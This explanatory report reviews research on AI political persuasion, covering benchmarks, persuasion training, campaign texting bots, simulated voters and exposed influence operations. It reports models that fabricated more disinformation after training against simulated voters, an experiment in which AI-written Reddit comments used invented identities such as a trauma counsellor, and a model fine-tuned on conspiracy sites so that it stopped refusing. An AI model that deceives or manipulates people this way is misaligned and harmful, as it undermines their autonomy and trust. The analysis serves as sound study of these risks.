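*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on seven newer models. Its two survey experiments, in August and November 2025, assigned 19,145 Americans to a chatbot or a comparison group. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The instruction made no difference on average, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Claude and Grok did slightly better with it, though those gains were small compared with their margins of error. Someone who learned the instruction from GPT-4o's results and then switched to GPT-5 would probably have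 been more persuasive without it.

The benchmark was designed mainly to compare chatbots with campaign ads. On immigration, chatbots increased the share of people who supported the policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video ad of up to a minute. On the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against the increase shifted support by 13.6 points. The estimate for an ad was 5.9 points, but it came from an earlier study because the researchers' own video failed to display. Claude models had the largest effects overall and Grok the smallest in both experiments. These figures measure changes in the share of supporters, so they can't be compared with the UK experiments' average shifts on a 100-point scale. People also spent longer with the chatbots than with the ads.

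Chen and colleagues then tried to find out why some conversations were persuasive, using a method that a system could apply to its own records. One language model read batches of conversations and proposed explanations, and another rated 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, was associated with larger changes of opinion, and rebutting their arguments with smaller ones.

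The researchers warn against treating these strategies as causes. A chatbot may suggest a petition because the person already agrees, and argue because the person is resisting. A system trained on such transcripts might learn to ask for signatures earlier and never argue back. To test whether that works, it would have to vary the strategy at random, as in an A/B test.

Skilled people also found it hard to learn from their own results. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's opinion and what the AI would have said instead. Afterwards they made 54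 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (95 percent interval −0.5 to 2.5).

Each debater had only about 18 past conversations to learn from. If opinion changes in single conversations have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 18 has a standard error of almost 5 points. Any difference a debater saw between two habits would therefore be mostly due to chance, and the same would be true for an AI system with 18 results in its notes.

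Selecting good persuaders may work better than coaching them. The same researchers ran a tournament in which 1,154 online workers held 9,475 conversations. The top tenth of workers later moved people by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen workers. Part of that gap may come from the winners' higher pay and three hours of practice.

Much of the AI's advantage over the debaters came from the length and speed of its replies, not from learning from past results. When the researchers limited it to replies as short and slow as a debater's, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

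### Changing the weights

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues seem to contradict the UK finding that supervised training barely helps. They trained a small open model in stages and had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny. First they trained the model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive texts. Supervised training on persuasive arguments then increased its persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations. The third stage, preference optimisation, trained the model to favour whichever argument in a pair had moved a reader further. This added only 0.03 standard deviations, which could be chance.

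The second stage used arguments that were not selected by their results, so it probably taught the model how to write an argument. Only the third stage used information about what had worked, and it had no clear effect. Each pair compared the reactions of individual readers, which are noisy. The gain of 0.30 is relative to a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, which may have been a weak starting point. GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text in this experiment, although GPT-4 has persuaded people in several others, so this experiment may have been poor at detecting persuasion.

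### Practising on simulated listeners

Collecting human reactions is expensive, so some researchers train models to persuade using conversations with other language models. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to persuade a larger model that played reluctant listeners. The situations involved health, money, work, education and relationships. Each listener had a hidden reason to resist, such as a dislike of pressure. A final yes or no says little about which reply made the difference, so the researchers measured progress during the conversation:

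1. The persuader writes a message and the listener replies.
2. In a separate copy of the conversation, software asks the listener three yes-or-no questions, for example whether it is becoming more open to the proposal. The software reads the probability that the listener gives to "yes".
3. If that probability has risen since the last turn, the persuader gets a reward. It gets another reward or a penalty for the listener's final decision.
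4. Training makes the rewarded replies more likely.

In 120 new scenarios, the trained persuader got full agreement 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 35.8 percent for a version without the turn-by-turn rewards and 25.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without this training. The trained model had learned to begin by asking about the listener's concerns. It also persuaded two models it had not practised on, one 45 percent of the time and the other 75 percent.

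The choice of reward mattered a great deal. When the researchers doubled the weight on turn-by-turn progress, full agreement fell to 30 percent, even though the persuader still made listeners just as favourable. Similarly, a campaign that chooses its ads by clicks can get more clicks without winning more votes.

Liu and colleagues did not test the persuader on people. Training on people would require interrupting them with questions or waiting for the outcome, because nobody can copy a person halfway through a conversation and read off a probability. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, likewise trained a small model against a simulated listener. Their 45 human participants only judged whether the listener's changes of opinion looked reasonable. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) also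 uses simulated users, and lists bias, drifting behaviour and sensitivity to small prompt changes as known problems with them.

A persuader can become very good at persuading a simulated listener that doesn't react as people do. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinions, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then partly drifted back. Ordinary language models told to play the listener did not reproduce these patterns and responded too readily to a naive persuader. The persuader that appeared best also varied with the simulated listener, so practice against an unrealistic one could reward skills that work poorly on people.

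### Winning simulated voters by making things up

El and Zou used simulated audiences to train two open models to write product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each message, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different biographies, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choice. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave.

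Simulated voters preferred the trained models' campaign statements to those of the untrained models in 52 to 55 percent of comparisons. The share of campaign statements containing disinformation also rose after training, from 5.7 to about 7 percent for Qwen and from 5.1 to 6.4 percent for Llama, although both models had instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o checked the statements for disinformation, and it mostly agreed with human reviewers on a sample of 100 messages.

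The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. After the same training, disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent of Llama's posts. The abstract also pairs a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with a 22.3 percent increase in disinformation, but the tables show that these figures come from different models.

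El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. On average, populist language in campaign statements still increased, by 19 percent, but disinformation did not. The harm therefore seems to depend partly on who is in the simulated audience. El and Zou suggest that training on real people might produce less fabrication, because real voters may know or look up facts that simulated voters lack.

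The researchers tested only the product pitches on people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, almost the same share as in the simulation. This is good evidence that training on simulated customers can produce product pitches that real people say they prefer. It does not show that the campaign statements would change anyone's vote.

Together with the UK experiments, this suggests that training models to persuade risks making them less accurate. But supervised training in the UK experiments made models more accurate, and one of El and Zou's models improved on social media.

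### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They award a symbol called a delta to comments that change their view or significantly challenge it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts. A person checked each comment before it was posted, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about 8 per 100 comments.

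The AI posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and called it unauthorised. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", as Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported.

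The university initially stood by its approval of the study, although the lead researcher received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the university later said it was investigating and that the results would not be published. The university also promised stricter ethics reviews.

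The best argument for such an experiment is that studies of paid volunteers who know they are being studied can't show how AI persuades people who don't know. But the forum's users had agreed to argue with each other, but not to be research subjects, and the experiment deceived them with invented identities whose supposed personal experiences gave the arguments weight. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called the experiment unethical but defended open experiments that serve the public.

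The deltas are weak evidence of how persuasive the AI was. People on this forum ask to be challenged, so they are probably easier to persuade than most, and they can award a delta without changing their minds. Without published results, readers can't properly judge how the AI compared with human commenters in similar discussions, or how much its false identities helped.

Deltas are still better feedback than likes because they at least concern persuasion, but an operator would learn from them slowly. Suppose the operator divided 1,783 comments, four months' worth, equally between two strategies, and one earned 8 deltas per 100 comments. The other would have to earn about 12 per 100 for the operator to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it was better, by the usual statistical standards. The operator would often miss a smaller difference.

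### Weaker effects, slower learning

A newer experiment resembled everyday chatbot use more than a debate forum. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

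The difference also affects how many people a system needs to learn from. The formula for comparing two groups gives about 120 people per group to detect an effect of 0.36 standard deviations and about 13,600 to detect one of 0.034. A system that persuaded quietly would need the larger number just to find out whether it was having any effect, and many more to compare two ways of persuading.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's strong results in studies have not led to visible persuasion outside them. One explanation, based on Kalla's result, is that people outside experiments rarely sit through a political argument with a chatbot. The lack of visible cases is weaker evidence, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to notice and few campaigns publish their results.

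### When writing is nearly free

At the prices in Hewitt and colleagues' campaign simulations, ten video ads cost $150,000 to make, and testing each on 500 people costs $12,500 in total. If AI made the ads for free, the full $162,500 would pay for 65,000 respondents.

The table shows what that would change in the earlier example, where ads have a spread of 0.5 points and responses have a standard deviation of 20. The last column is the winner's expected true lead over the average ad, in percentage points.

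| Plan | Ads | People per ad | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for ads and test them | 10 | 500 | 0.38 |
| Free ads, no extra respondents | 30 | 167 | 0.31 |
| Free ads, savings spent on respondents | 30 | 2,167 | 0.78 |
| The same, but the ads differ half as much | 30 | 2,167 | 0.26 |

Ads that cost nothing to make are worth little unless the campaign also measures more people's reactions. If it spends the savings on more respondents, the best number of ads to test is about 30, and the gain doubles. Human responses, which were a small part of the original cost, then become the scarce input.

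The last row shows why variety matters as much as price. A campaign would do better to test ten ads that really differ than 30 versions of the same idea, because the best of 30 similar ads will be little better than the rest. The commercial models in the UK experiments may also have produced too little variety, since the reward model had few real alternatives among their replies.

If the $1 million Senate campaign in the earlier calculation could make 30 ads for free with AI and spent its whole $120,000 testing budget on respondents, the total would rise from about 6,700 votes to about 8,000. That assumes AI-made ads are as varied and as persuasive as filmed ones. The calculation also uses production costs for video, and AI saves less money on emails, texts and posts because they were already cheap to write.

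A reward model can partly solve the shortage because it can score new drafts without asking anyone. But it must first be trained on human reactions, and it needs new ones when the issues or the public mood change. At $2.50 each, the price used in the simulations, 56,283 responses would cost about $140,000, and a nine-minute conversation probably costs more than a short survey about a video.

Unpaid participants may be even harder to find. In one real-world case, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in the journal Science. At that rate, someone would have to approach about six million people to collect as many conversations as the UK researchers used.

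## How do campaigns use AI texting and simulated voters to choose messages?

In the 2025 and 2026 US elections, campaigns used AI texting to answer voters' questions, record their concerns and sometimes try to win them over. Texting gives campaigns replies from real voters, but only from the few who choose to answer. Simulated voters always answer and can help weed out weak drafts cheaply, but a campaign can't know how well they rank messages until it has tested some of the same messages on people.

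### A chatbot that texts for the candidate

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, used AI chatbots in his campaign to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). He did so although he calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people have not accepted. Parsi said it was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, and that he saw the bots as another way to make people feel listened to.

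A campaign texting bot is a language model given campaign-approved material and instructions on how to deal with voters. Convos, one of the companies that sell these bots, bases its models entirely on the candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), the Republican strategist Eric Wilson says that a person nearly always writes and sends the first text, and the model takes over if the voter replies. Convos advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question instead of the usual block of text with a link at the end, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*.

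The bots answer questions about subjects such as police reform, schools and taxes. Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, says they reply within 30 seconds in any language. CBS News reports that the bots also record what voters care about, and Javaid reports that campaigns use this information to shape later messages.

Voters don't always know that a machine is answering. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose this in the first message, but most of the debate is about what campaigns should do where no law applies. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, thinks it is unethical to let generative AI talk to voters, even with a disclaimer. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which serves progressive groups, worries that the bots will give false information or that people will get them to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both men have a commercial reason to object,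 because their companies sell the older kind of texting. Rifkin's worry is still a practical one for any campaign, since a screenshot of one bad reply can reach far more people than the original conversation.

### How many voters talk back?

Parsi confirmed that he used the bots. Nearly all the figures on how widely campaigns use them come from the companies that sell them. Convos told Javaid that it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, was aiming for more than 100 in 2026, and was about halfway there by July. Vector Political, a competitor, had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Most of its clients don't want publicity. Marty Santalucia, a partner in the company, said the clients wanted to protect their methods and nobody knew how the public would react.

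Santalucia also said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. If each of the 2.5 million texts had gone to a different person, 125,000 to 250,000 people would have replied and 12,500 to 50,000 would have had long exchanges. The company's count of conversations falls in the second range, so the company probably didn't count people who sent one answer or asked the campaign to stop.

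On these figures, between 0.5 and 2 percent of the people who get a text end up in a long exchange with the bot. The rate was similar in the case mentioned earlier, where 73 of 8,000 people (about 0.9 percent) were willing to talk politics with an AI. The rate could fall as more campaigns adopt the technology. Jessica Alter, whose organisation Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that political texting used to work until campaigns overused it. A woman in Cleveland said she got up to five political texts a day and couldn't tell who was sending them.

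### What the replies can teach

Santalucia described the technology as a way for campaigns to listen at a scale they had never managed. Campaigns can use the replies to learn which questions voters ask and how they word them, but the replies are a poor guide to how common a concern is, because people who care about the subject of a text are more likely to answer it.

Suppose a campaign texts 10,000 voters about housing, which is the main concern of 2,000 of them. If 12 percent of those 2,000 reply and 4 percent of the others do, the campaign gets 560 replies. People whose main concern is housing send 43 percent of the replies, though they make up only 20 percent of the voters texted. A second campaign that opened with crime would get replies from a different mix of people, and so form a different impression of what voters in the same town care about.

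The replies don't show which message persuades, either. To find out, a campaign could randomise voters after they answer the first text, so that the people in each group are equally willing to talk. Software could assign each voter to one of two ways of arguing or to a neutral control chat, and later ask everyone how they intend to vote. The campaign would have to follow up those who stopped replying, as with people who quit a survey.

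Such a test would still need many conversations. If background questions reduce the standard deviation of people's votes to 25 points, showing that one way of arguing beats another by one point takes about 9,800 people per group. That single comparison would require nearly 20,000 conversations, about as many as Vector Political held for all its clients in the first half of 2026. A campaign that only wanted to pick the better of the two could run a much smaller test, as with ads, but it would choose wrongly more often.

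CBS News and NPR describe AI texting bots that collect people's concerns and campaigns that adjust their messages in response. This is closer to gathering suggestions on a very large scale than to running an A/B test. Some vendors may well run randomised comparisons routinely, since the software makes them easy, but outsiders would rarely hear of it because the vendors' clients are reluctant to talk.

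### Do the conversations persuade?

CBS News reports that early research suggests the approach can work. The experiments on AI conversation described earlier support this for people who finish a discussion, but most voters who get an unexpected text ignore it.

Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people, 1 percent of them have a long conversation, and each conversation raises the chance of voting for the candidate by 5 percentage points, which is a generous assumption near an election. The campaign gains 50 votes, or 0.05 points averaged across everyone it texted. That might be good value if the texts are cheap enough, but a field experiment comparing people who were and weren't texted would need about 3.9 million people per group to detect it. If the campaign instead randomises people after they reply, the test includes only people who are talking to the bot, and about 400 per group would be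 enough to detect a 5-point effect.

Reply counts and conversation length are no substitute for such a test because they measure engagement, not persuasion. Santalucia said that people sometimes talk to the company's bot for hours, but they may be lonely, amused, already supporters or trying to make the bot say something stupid.

### $187 million of AI-made ads

AI's growth in campaigns is easiest to see in advertising. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports a count by the journalism organisation Poynter. Spending on these ads was more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 elections, and 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The multiple is so large because the 2024 total was very small, at most about $62,000 by these figures.

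Earlier counts were lower. By September, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 AI ads backed by just under $80 million, and considered this an undercount. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the total at $137 million by October and reports that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI. The three totals may be based on different definitions of an AI ad, so they are a rough guide to how fast spending grew in the last weeks.

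None of this is evidence of message testing. The totals measure what campaigns paid to show the ads, and a campaign can spend millions showing an ad it never tested. The September figures average almost $490,000 per ad, compared with about $7.50 for each version of the Trump campaign's Facebook ads in 2016, so much of the money went to showing a fairly small number of ads many times. The public record would be the same whether a campaign tested a hundred AI drafts and aired the best one or made a single draft and aired it untested.

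Campaigns have reason to test AI-made ads in particular. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), Andrew Cuomo drew wide criticism for AI-made ads about Zohran Mamdani in the 2025 New York mayoral race, and growing evidence suggests such ads can backfire. A campaign could check by producing the same script with actors and with AI, then showing each version to a random group. If viewers respond worse to the AI version, the campaign has to weigh the savings on production against the lost votes.

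### How simulated voters rank messages

Instead of waiting for voters to reply, a campaign can use a language model to simulate their answers. Lisa Argyle, Ethan Busby and colleagues, some of whom later ran the immigration experiment with GPT-4, introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They gave GPT-3 short life stories built from the answers of real survey participants and had it fill in other details, such as how the person had voted. The simulated answers, which they called a "silicon sample", often matched the patterns in the real surveys, including differences between groups.

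Message testing takes a few more steps:

1. The campaign puts together profiles of voters. In the simplest version, which Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* (2026) describes, a profile is a line or two of demographics, such as a white woman with a college degree. More careful versions draw the profiles from census data, surveys and voter files, so that the whole set resembles the electorate.
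2. Software gives the model one profile at a time and tells it to answer as that person would.
3. The model reads a draft message in this role and rates how likely it is to vote for the candidate. A fresh copy with the same profile gives a rating without the message, or after a placebo.
4. The software subtracts the second rating from the first, averages the differences over all the profiles and ranks the drafts.

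A simulated voter can see every draft as if for the first time, so chance differences in who sees which draft don't affect the comparison. Unlike real voters, simulated ones always respond, and a strategist can keep asking them questions. Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* (2024) gives the example of comparing position A with position B, then variations on each, then the reactions of men and women separately.

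Adding simulated voters does not improve accuracy the way adding real people does. People's quirks are independent and tend to cancel out, but ten thousand profiles run on one model share that model's errors. If the model overestimates how much older voters like a certain kind of testimonial, the profiles will repeat that error, and the large sample will make the wrong result look precise.

Some simulations imitate a focus group instead of a survey. *Focus Agent* (2024) describes a system in which an AI moderator plans the discussion in stages and leads a group of AI participants through it. Its developers used ChatGPT because GPT-4 produced similar opinions in pilot tests but cost 20 times as much.

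It is less clear how many campaigns have used simulated voters. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who has studied campaign technology since 1996, says in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) that she wouldn't be surprised if a couple of important Senate campaigns experimented with them in 2026. She expects them to be the new cutting-edge tool in the 2028 presidential race. Her expectations are much weaker evidence of use than a candidate's statement that his campaign is texting with bots.

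### How accurate are the rankings?

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), by Luke Hewitt (who also led the Swayable analysis), Ashwini Ashokkumar and others. They collected 70 survey experiments on national samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants, and had GPT-4 simulate the responses. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 overall and at 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training.

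Those figures would probably be much lower if a campaign used the model to rank its own drafts. The 70 experiments covered many subjects, and some of their treatments worked far better than others. Similar ads are harder to rank because their effects are closer together. If the model's errors stayed the same size but the drafts' effects varied only a fifth as much as those in the archive, the correlation would fall from 0.85 to about 0.31. The fifth is only an illustration, and newer models may make smaller errors than GPT-4 did.

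Tests of simulated polls have been less encouraging. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) summarises one by the data journalist G. Elliott Morris and the survey company Verasight. They asked several models to reproduce Americans' approval of Donald Trump and their voting intentions for Congress. The models missed the true shares by 4 to 23 percentage points. The error averaged about 8 points for the main demographic groups but reached 15 for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump and 30 for Pacific Islanders. The best model almost never answered "don't know", whereas about 3 percent of people did.

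These errors concern how many people hold a view, while message testing depends on differences between messages. If a model overstates Black voters' disapproval of Trump by 15 points for every ad, the error cancels when the software subtracts one ad's rating from another's. But some error can remain when the starting figure is too high. A simulated group that starts at 95 percent disapproval can rise only 5 points, so a strong attack ad and a weak one will look much the same. A model that is so wrong about a group's current views is probably also poor at predicting what would change them. The errors were largest for the smaller groups, which campaigns might be most tempted to simulate because they are the hardest to reach with a survey.

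Simulated voters also often vary too little. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, told Karpas that language models imitate average behaviour well but outliers badly, although outliers influence other people's politics. A message test could therefore miss an ad's main weakness. For example, an ad that slightly pleases most viewers but infuriates one in twenty would do well with a panel of simulated moderates.

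Simulated voters may also be too easy to persuade. *Marginal Moments* describes a test of AI personas that the polling company Ipsos ran during Britain's 2024 general election. After reading statements from local candidates, four out of five personas switched their preference to a different party. Leaflets don't have effects that large on real voters, whose choices barely change on average late in a campaign. Exaggerated effects alone would not spoil a ranking of messages, since survey experiments exaggerate effects too. But the Ipsos personas also favoured candidates with links to the area, so a campaign that used them to choose a leaflet would always pick one that stressed local ties. Ipsos recommends the personas for early creative work and acknowledges that they can't fully reproduce how people decide.

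### When should a party rely on them?

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to explain when campaigns should use simulated voters, starting from what the campaign wants to know. It argues that learning how voters make sense of an issue together requires a real focus group, even when little is at stake, because simulated participants can't reproduce how people form views in conversation. Simulation suits narrower jobs, such as comparing many versions of a message or checking how a message might hold up after a scandal.

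For those narrower jobs, the evidence that a campaign needs depends on what a mistake would cost.

| What the result will be used for | Minimum the framework asks for |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming and rough shortlists | Profiles that a model makes up from a prompt, or profiles based on data |
| Limited, reversible choices, such as scheduling or drafting answers to common questions | Profiles based on data about real voters, with a quick check on people |
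| Paid advertising, targeting and field experiments | The same check on people, which is now compulsory, plus focus groups or experiments with real voters before anything goes out |

Novelli and colleagues illustrate this with an invented party that has three messages for swing voters. Simulated voters respond most strongly to message A but doubt its credibility. They rank B second and show little interest in C. The party then holds three focus groups with real swing voters, who have different doubts about A and respond most strongly to B. The party chooses B, simulates an opponent's attacks on it and finds it vulnerable on cost. It then rewrites the message and tests the new version on a final group of real people.

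The framework's warnings about relying on simulation are sensible, but it gives too much weight to focus groups, which cannot show that message B changes more votes than message A. The invented example also doesn't show whether message C was weak, because simulated voters rejected it and no real voter saw it.

Two of the paper's warnings concern campaign staff. Simulations cost so little that a faction within a party can keep running them until its favourite message wins, which the researchers call "results shopping". This is the same mistake as checking an A/B test every day and stopping when the result looks good. Staff who always choose simulations because they are faster may also lose the skill of interpreting real conversations. The researchers reject critics' comparison of this concern to complaints about calculators, arguing that judging whether people in a room are agreeing out of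 politeness takes years of practice and that a party can't rebuild that skill in the middle of a crisis.

They would also ban outright simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, tuning messages to keep groups of people from voting, and refining disinformation on simulated audiences. They admit that the bans would need enforcement and that hostile states could use the same tools. The first ban is surprisingly strict, since campaigns already test attack ads on real people who support the other side, and it is hard to see why testing them on a simulation would be worse.

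### What a rough ranking is worth

Even a poor simulation can be useful if a campaign uses it only to choose which drafts to test on real people. In the earlier example, messages have a spread of 0.5 points and the campaign can afford to test ten of them on 500 people each. Suppose an AI model writes 100 drafts for almost nothing, and simulated voters rank them. The campaign can run the top-ranked draft without further testing, or it can test the top ten on real people and run the one that scores best. The table shows the chosen draft's expected true lead over the average draft, in percentage points, for different correlations between the simulated scores and the drafts' true effects. The last column is approximate.

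| Correlation with true effects | Run the simulation's favourite | Test its ten favourites on people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.90 |

At a correlation of 0.3, screening raises the gain from 0.38 points to 0.61 without adding respondents. Used alone, the same simulation would do only as well as the human test does on ten random drafts. At a correlation of zero, screening does no harm, because it amounts to picking ten drafts at random. If the simulation tends to rank worse drafts higher, screening reduces the gain, to about 0.09 at a correlation of −0.3.

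In the bottom row, with 500 people per draft, the human test scores correlate at only 0.49 with the true effects. A simulation that really achieved 0.85 would be the better judge, so a campaign should combine the two rather than rely on the human scores alone. But no campaign knows in advance how well a simulation's predictions will correlate with the true effects of its own drafts, and the 0.85 comes from experiments that were easier to tell apart.

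A campaign can estimate the correlation by including a few randomly chosen rejected drafts in the human test. If they do as well as the selected drafts, the simulation isn't helping. The estimate will be very rough with ten or fifteen drafts, but it improves over a season of tests. Including rejected drafts would also have given message C a chance to be tested on people.

AI texting can help campaigns draft messages. Voters who reply to a bot raise real objections in their own words, often ones that no staff member would have thought of, and these are good material for new drafts. Campaigns can then use simulated voters to narrow down the drafts and test the rest in a randomised trial, which can include the many people who would never have answered the text.

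## Do the influence operations that have been exposed test their messages?

Exposed influence operations write many versions of their messages, and some count the reactions, but none of the best-documented cases includes a randomised comparison. When operators changed what they published, they seem to have followed a manager's instructions more often than they responded to the audience. The evidence has a large gap because AI developers can watch an operator write messages but usually can't see how people respond.

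### Four rungs

"Testing" covers several activities, which form a ladder with four rungs:

- Making variants: the operators write several versions of a message.
- Counting reactions: they record views, likes, shares, replies or press coverage.
- Changing output in response: they let those reactions influence what they publish next.
- Randomised comparison: they run an A/B test.

An operator can learn something without randomising. If posts about electricity prices keep doing better than posts about tariffs, it makes sense to write more about electricity prices. But without random assignment, the operator can't tell whether those posts did better because of their message or because of a bigger account, a busier news day or a friendlier audience.

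The table shows the highest rung for which there is evidence in operations that Anthropic and OpenAI exposed in 2025 and 2026.

| Operation | Highest rung | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial network of over 100 accounts (2025) | Making variants | Replies in the voices of many political personas |
| French agency with 70 fake news sites | Making variants | One story rewritten in opposite directions |
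| Kenyan political posts | Making variants | Batches of 50 posts on one theme |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Making variants | Fixed batches of 15 headlines |
| Posts linked to the Russian network Rybar | Making variants | Seven posts from one prompt |
| Chinese posts about US data centres | Making variants | Comments and cartoons, plus a written plan to test |
| International Burke Institute | Making variants, perhaps counting | Promotional posts and summaries of channels' activity |
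| Malaysian election platform | Counting reactions | Dashboards of likes and views |
| Chinese police "cyber special operations" | Counting reactions | A tally of widely shared posts |
| Russian front organisation in Latin America | Counting reactions | Reports to superiors about press coverage |
| Iranian exile network | Changing output in response | Live conversations with an impersonated man's contacts |

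Five of these come from Anthropic's report of September 2026, which describes nine operations. The other four produced radio scripts, news copy, planning documents and testimony for the United Nations, and there is no sign that anyone compared versions. Anthropic describes no randomised comparison in any of the nine.

### Many versions, no comparison

The operator in Kenya gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags and got back 50 posts at a time. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator wanted the posts to look like spontaneous comments from many different people, so all 50 were useful, whereas someone testing messages would publish a few to find out which to keep. The operator used the same template to promote retail brands.

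In Bangladesh, one person ran a program that had Claude write 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, in support of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories in total. A second program could schedule the operation's videos on YouTube a month ahead. If the person scheduled videos that far ahead, they would have to change the schedule to choose among them based on viewers' latest reactions.

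The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most drew little visible engagement. Comparing the opposite versions of a story would not show which slant was more persuasive, because each version went to a different audience.

The network's coverage of the Democratic Republic of Congo did attract followers. In the network's first weeks, most of the personas that followed its accounts on X had ties to the country, and its Congo page became the most shared. The network published 318 articles about Congo. The agency may have noticed this response and written more on the subject, but Anthropic also found signs that one or more customers had a stake in Congo's conflict with Rwanda. A paying customer would explain the focus even if the agency learned nothing from its audience.

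*Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, a February 2026 report by OpenAI, gives a clear example of how raw counts can mislead. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, generated seven posts with a single prompt. Six appeared on X, each from a different account. One got more than 150,000 views and another 57.

The first post got thousands of times as many views as the second, but most of that gap disappears after adjusting for the number of followers. The first account had more than 600,000 followers and the second had 827. The first post got about one view for every four followers and the second about one for every 15. The remaining difference could come from the wording, the time of day, the platform's algorithm or the number of real people among the followers. Only one account posted each wording, so the figures don't show how much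 each of these contributed.

An operator who posts everything from one channel has slightly better data. OpenAI (2025) describes an operation that posted 56 videos on a TikTok channel presented by an AI newsreader. Views per video ranged from 87 to 63,300. Differences in followers between accounts can't explain that range, but the videos also differed in subject and timing. OpenAI found no evidence that people reshared the videos or that the media cited them.

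### Views that the operator ordered

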